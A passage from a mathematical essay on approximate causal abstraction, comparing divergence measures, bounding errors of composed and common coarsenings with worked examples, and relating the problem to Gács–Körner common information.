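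| Models compared | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Jensen–Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|
| M and M′ | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| M′ and M″ | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Sum of the two steps | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| M and M″ | 1.52 | 0.37 |

By the Kullback–Leibler measure, the whole simplification is more than twice as bad as its two steps together. M gives a 39% chance that T is above 1, while M″ gives about 1%. (Rischel and Weichwald print 0.01%, but their formulas give 1.2%.)

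The divergence averages over its first distribution, which changes from one step to the next. M″ makes temperatures of 4 or more about a hundred times less likely than M′ does. This adds little to the divergence when we average over M′, where such temperatures occur 3% of the time, but a lot when we average over M, where they occur 17% of the time. Rischel and Weichwald prove that two steps can have divergences as small as we like while the divergence for the whole is as large as we like.

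The Jensen–Shannon distance does satisfy the requirement. Toss a fair coin to choose one of two distributions, and draw a sample from it. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the amount of information the sample gives about the coin, and the distance is its square root. In bits, it runs from 0 for equal distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. (The table uses natural logarithms. In bits, its distances would be about 1.2 times as large.)

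The bound needs two properties of d: the triangle inequality, and that applying the same map to two distributions never moves them further apart. In the notation of the first section, the triangle inequality gives

d(R[ω′(ω(i))], τ′(τ(P[i]))) ≤ d(R[ω′(ω(i))], τ′(Q[ω(i)])) + d(τ′(Q[ω(i)]), τ′(τ(P[i]))).

The first term on the right is at most the error of the step from M′ to M″. In the second term, τ′ acts on two distributions whose distance is at most the error of the step from M to M′, and τ′ cannot increase that distance. Total variation also has both properties.

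The bound can fail for distances that depend on how far apart the states are. One example is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability we must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. If we relabel two states that are 1 apart as states that are 2 apart, the Wasserstein distance between distributions on them doubles. Rischel and Weichwald note that the bound holds again if we allow only maps that never stretch distances. Beckers and colleagues also start from a distance between states. They show that if we first approximate the detailed model with error α and then abstract exactly, the total error is at most kα, where k is the largest factor by which the abstraction stretches the differences between the two detailed models' predictions.

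They let the researcher choose the distance, because one researcher may care about errors in predicted height and another may not. Rischel and Weichwald object that this forces us to decide how important the coarse variables are when we have only just invented them.

### Categories with errors

An enriched category replaces the set of arrows between two objects with something that has more structure. For example, the category of probability tables becomes enriched in metric spaces when we measure the Jensen–Shannon distance between tables with the same inputs and outputs. The enrichment requires that composing with another table never increases this distance.

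For causal models, Rischel and Weichwald attach an error e(f) to every arrow f and require

e(g ∘ f) ≤ e(f) + e(g).

We can't define an approximate pushout by fixing a positive error tolerance and using the ordinary definition, because the arrows within that tolerance generally don't form a category. For example, two arrows with error 0.1 may compose to one with error 0.2. The problem doesn't arise for arrows with error 0, since 0 + 0 = 0.

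Ignoring the errors also fails, because an arrow then exists between two models whether or not their predictions agree. If two models have the same variables and values, the identity map is an arrow in both directions, so the models are isomorphic however different their mechanisms are. A pushout in this category therefore wouldn't determine the mechanisms of the common coarsening.

### Many small errors can make a large one

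Let X take the values 0 to 20, and let Y be a binary effect with P(Y=1 | do(X=k)) = 0.05k. The even abstraction merges 0 with 1, 2 with 3 and so on, and leaves 20 alone. The odd abstraction leaves 0 alone and merges 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on. The probability that Y=1 varies by at most 0.05 within a cell, so if both coarse models predict each cell's midpoint, their errors are at most 0.025.

Their finest common coarsening merges all 21 values, because the even abstraction links 0 to 1, the odd one links 1 to 2, and so on up to 20. The effects in this single cell range from 0 to 1, so its best prediction is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 when we force X to 0 or 20. The error also rises when measured by Jensen–Shannon distance, from about 0.11 bits^½ for each abstraction to about 0.56 for the common coarsening.

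Making the steps between effects smaller doesn't reduce the error of the common coarsening. If X takes the values 0 to N and the effect of k is k/N, each abstraction has error 1/(2N), but the common coarsening still has error 1/2. So the errors of two abstractions don't, by themselves, usefully bound the error of their common coarsening.

This is consistent with the bound on composites. We reach the common coarsening by first applying the even abstraction, with error 0.025, and then merging all its cells. The second step has error 0.5, because the even model correctly predicts 1 for the cell {20} and the merged model predicts 0.5. The composite also has error 0.5, which is below the sum of the two errors, 0.525, as the bound requires. The bound doesn't limit the error of the second step.

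For exact abstractions, we moved along a chain of values with equal effects to prove that the second step has no error. The values at the two ends also have equal effects, however long the chain is. With approximate abstractions, a difference of 0.05 per link can grow to 1 over 20 links.

Short chains are therefore safer. Suppose both abstractions have error at most ε, and any two parent settings that the common coarsening merges are connected by a chain of at most L links. Two linked settings have effects within ε of the same coarse prediction, so their effects differ by at most 2ε. The effects of any two merged settings then differ by at most 2Lε. In our example, this limit is 2 × 20 × 0.025 = 1, which the values 0 and 20 reach.

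We can also describe the failure as the loss of the shared source. Beckers and colleagues prove that an approximate abstraction that groups variables into blocks is exact for some altered version of the detailed model. The altered effects are 0.025, 0.025, 0.125, 0.125 and so on for the even abstraction, and 0, 0.075, 0.075, 0.175 and so on for the odd one. These disagree about X = 1, so no single detailed model makes both abstractions exact, and our existence proofs for exact pushouts don't apply.

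### Approximating a cycle

Tolerating errors can also help. In the earlier example of the chain X → Z → Y with a separate W, no acyclic model on the blocks XWY and Z is exact, because forcing either block changes the other.

An approximate model can keep the arrow from XWY to Z and omit the effect of Z on Y. When we force Z to 1, it predicts Y = 1 with probability 0.5 instead of the true 0.8, an error of 0.3 in total variation. No acyclic model on these blocks has a smaller error. If Z has no effect on XWY in the model, the model must give the same probability in two cases where the true probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, so its error is at least 0.3. If XWY has no effect on Z, the true probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, and the error is at least 0.4.

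Whether an error of 0.3 is acceptable depends on the use, but the error shrinks with the effect we ignore. If Y equalled Z with probability 0.51 instead of 0.8, the error would be 0.01. The exact theory would still require contracting all four variables into one, which seems like a lot of detail to lose to avoid an error of one percentage point.

Beckers and colleagues give a similar example, in which three variables form a chain of copies and the coarse model merges the two ends. They show that the coarse model is an approximate abstraction, but no choice of acyclic mechanisms for the same coarse variables would make it exact. So an approximate abstraction isn't always an exact one whose coarse mechanisms are slightly off.

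### Noise and shared information

Exact common coarsenings are also unstable under noise. Information theorists know this from Gács and Körner's work on what two correlated variables have in common. The Gács–Körner common part of X and Y is the most detailed variable we can compute from X alone and also from Y alone. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems based on common information* (Banerjee, 2015) describes how to find it with the same linking recipe we used for pushouts of sets, taking the possible pairs of values as the source.

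Let X and Y be fair bits that always match. The only links are 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, so there are two components, and X and Y share one bit. Moving 0.01 of the probability from the pair (0, 0) to the pair (0, 1) adds a link that joins the two components into one, so X and Y no longer share any bits. But they still match 99% of the time, and learning one gives about 0.93 bits of information about the other.

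The problem is even worse for causal models, because we have to count every state that some allowed intervention can produce. Two bits may always match when we don't intervene, but they have no common part if even one allowed intervention sometimes makes them differ.

Gács and Körner did allow some disagreement. Suppose one person sees a long sequence of X's, another sees the matching Y's, and each computes something from their own sequence. *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (2023) describes Gács-Körner common information as the rate at which both can extract the same randomness, where the probability that their results agree only has to approach 1 as the sequences get longer. Banerjee reports that allowing this disagreement doesn't improve the rate, which is still the information in the exact common part. For our noisy bits, reading out the sequences fails because 1,000 pairs all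 match only 0.004% of the time, and the theorem shows that no cleverer method works either.

Allowing a fixed probability of disagreement doesn't fix the problem with the original definition. According to *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022), the maximum rate in Gács and Körner's formulation is the same for every permitted probability strictly between 0 and 1. In a later formulation by Csiszár and Narayan, which measures the common part by its entropy, the maximum does depend on this probability, but some of the extra entropy may not be shared. For example, one person could report their whole sequence on rare occasions and nothing otherwise, while the other always reports nothing.

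### What would an approximate version have to give up?

The noisy bits show that if a rule requires exact agreement between the two routes, its result must change abruptly when a little noise appears. Information theorists have proposed several ways to relax this requirement.

*From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) describes a proposal by Salamatian and colleagues, who accept a function f of X if Y leaves at most δ bits of uncertainty about f(X). For our noisy bits, Y leaves about 0.07 bits of uncertainty about X, so X itself is accepted again once δ is slightly larger than that. The review also describes a version that allows the common part W to be random and, in practice, penalises differences between the distribution of W given X and its distribution given Y. If the two distributions had to be equal for every possible pair of values, allowing randomness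 would gain nothing, because the equality would spread along the links as before.

Banerjee discusses a third proposal, assisted common information, which describes each candidate Q by three numbers: how much information Q adds about Y once X is known, how much it adds about X once Y is known, and how much dependence remains between X and Y once Q is known. For the noisy bits, choosing Q = X gives 0, 0.07 and 0 bits, while a constant Q gives 0, 0 and 0.93 bits. Neither choice is best on all three measures, so the proposal yields a range of trade-offs instead of a single common part.

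All three proposals deal with one joint distribution. A causal version would also have to deal with interventions, and the 21-value example shows why that is harder. Suppose we let the even and odd abstractions both map to a model with only two values of X, low and high. The even one sends 0–9 to low and the rest to high, and the odd one sends 0–10 to low and the rest to high. They disagree only at X = 10. If the coarse model predicts Y = 1 with probability 0.25 for low and 0.75 for high, its error is 0.25 by either route. With more cells, we get better predictions but more disagreement:

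| Cells of X in the coarse model | Values of X on which the routes disagree | Largest error in predicting Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.05 |

If all 21 values are equally likely, the two-cell model's routes disagree less than 5% of the time. But if we intervene to set X to 10, they always disagree. To count this as approximate agreement, we have to either average over interventions, which gives up the worst-case guarantee, or treat low and high as close, which requires a distance between coarse values.

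We would have to give up universality as well. In the five-cell model in the table, the two routes disagree at 4, 8, 12 and 16. We can shift the boundaries to move the disagreements to 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17, or to 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18, or to 3, 7, 11, 15 and 19, without raising the error above 0.1. A universal model would have to map to all four models. If its two routes agreed at a value of X, they would still agree after any further map, so they must disagree wherever the routes of any of the four models do. Its routes would therefore disagree at every value from 1 to 19 and agree only at 0 and 20, even though each of the four models has at most five disagreements.

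Random maps can keep the errors in predicting Y small, but the coarse model can still get the relation between X and Y wrong. Suppose each abstraction sends a cell to high with a probability equal to its prediction for Y in that cell, and the coarse Y copies the coarse X. The routes then never differ by more than 0.05, and the predictions for Y are within 0.025 of the truth. But the coarse X is now little more than a simulated Y. When we force X to 10 in the detailed model and then coarsen, the coarse X and Y agree only half of the time, while in the coarse model they always agree. Maps that don't respect copying cause this kind of trouble, which is why the functor frameworks required deterministic ones. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues, 2023) uses random maps only as an aid to computation. Its algorithm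 searches for the value maps between two given models that minimise the worst-case error, and it pushes the random maps towards deterministic ones as it goes.

We could search for a common coarsening in a similar way, but minimising the error is not enough when the coarse model isn't given in advance, because the one-state model always has error 0. We would also have to choose how much accuracy to trade for detail, and different choices would give different common coarsenings of the same two models.
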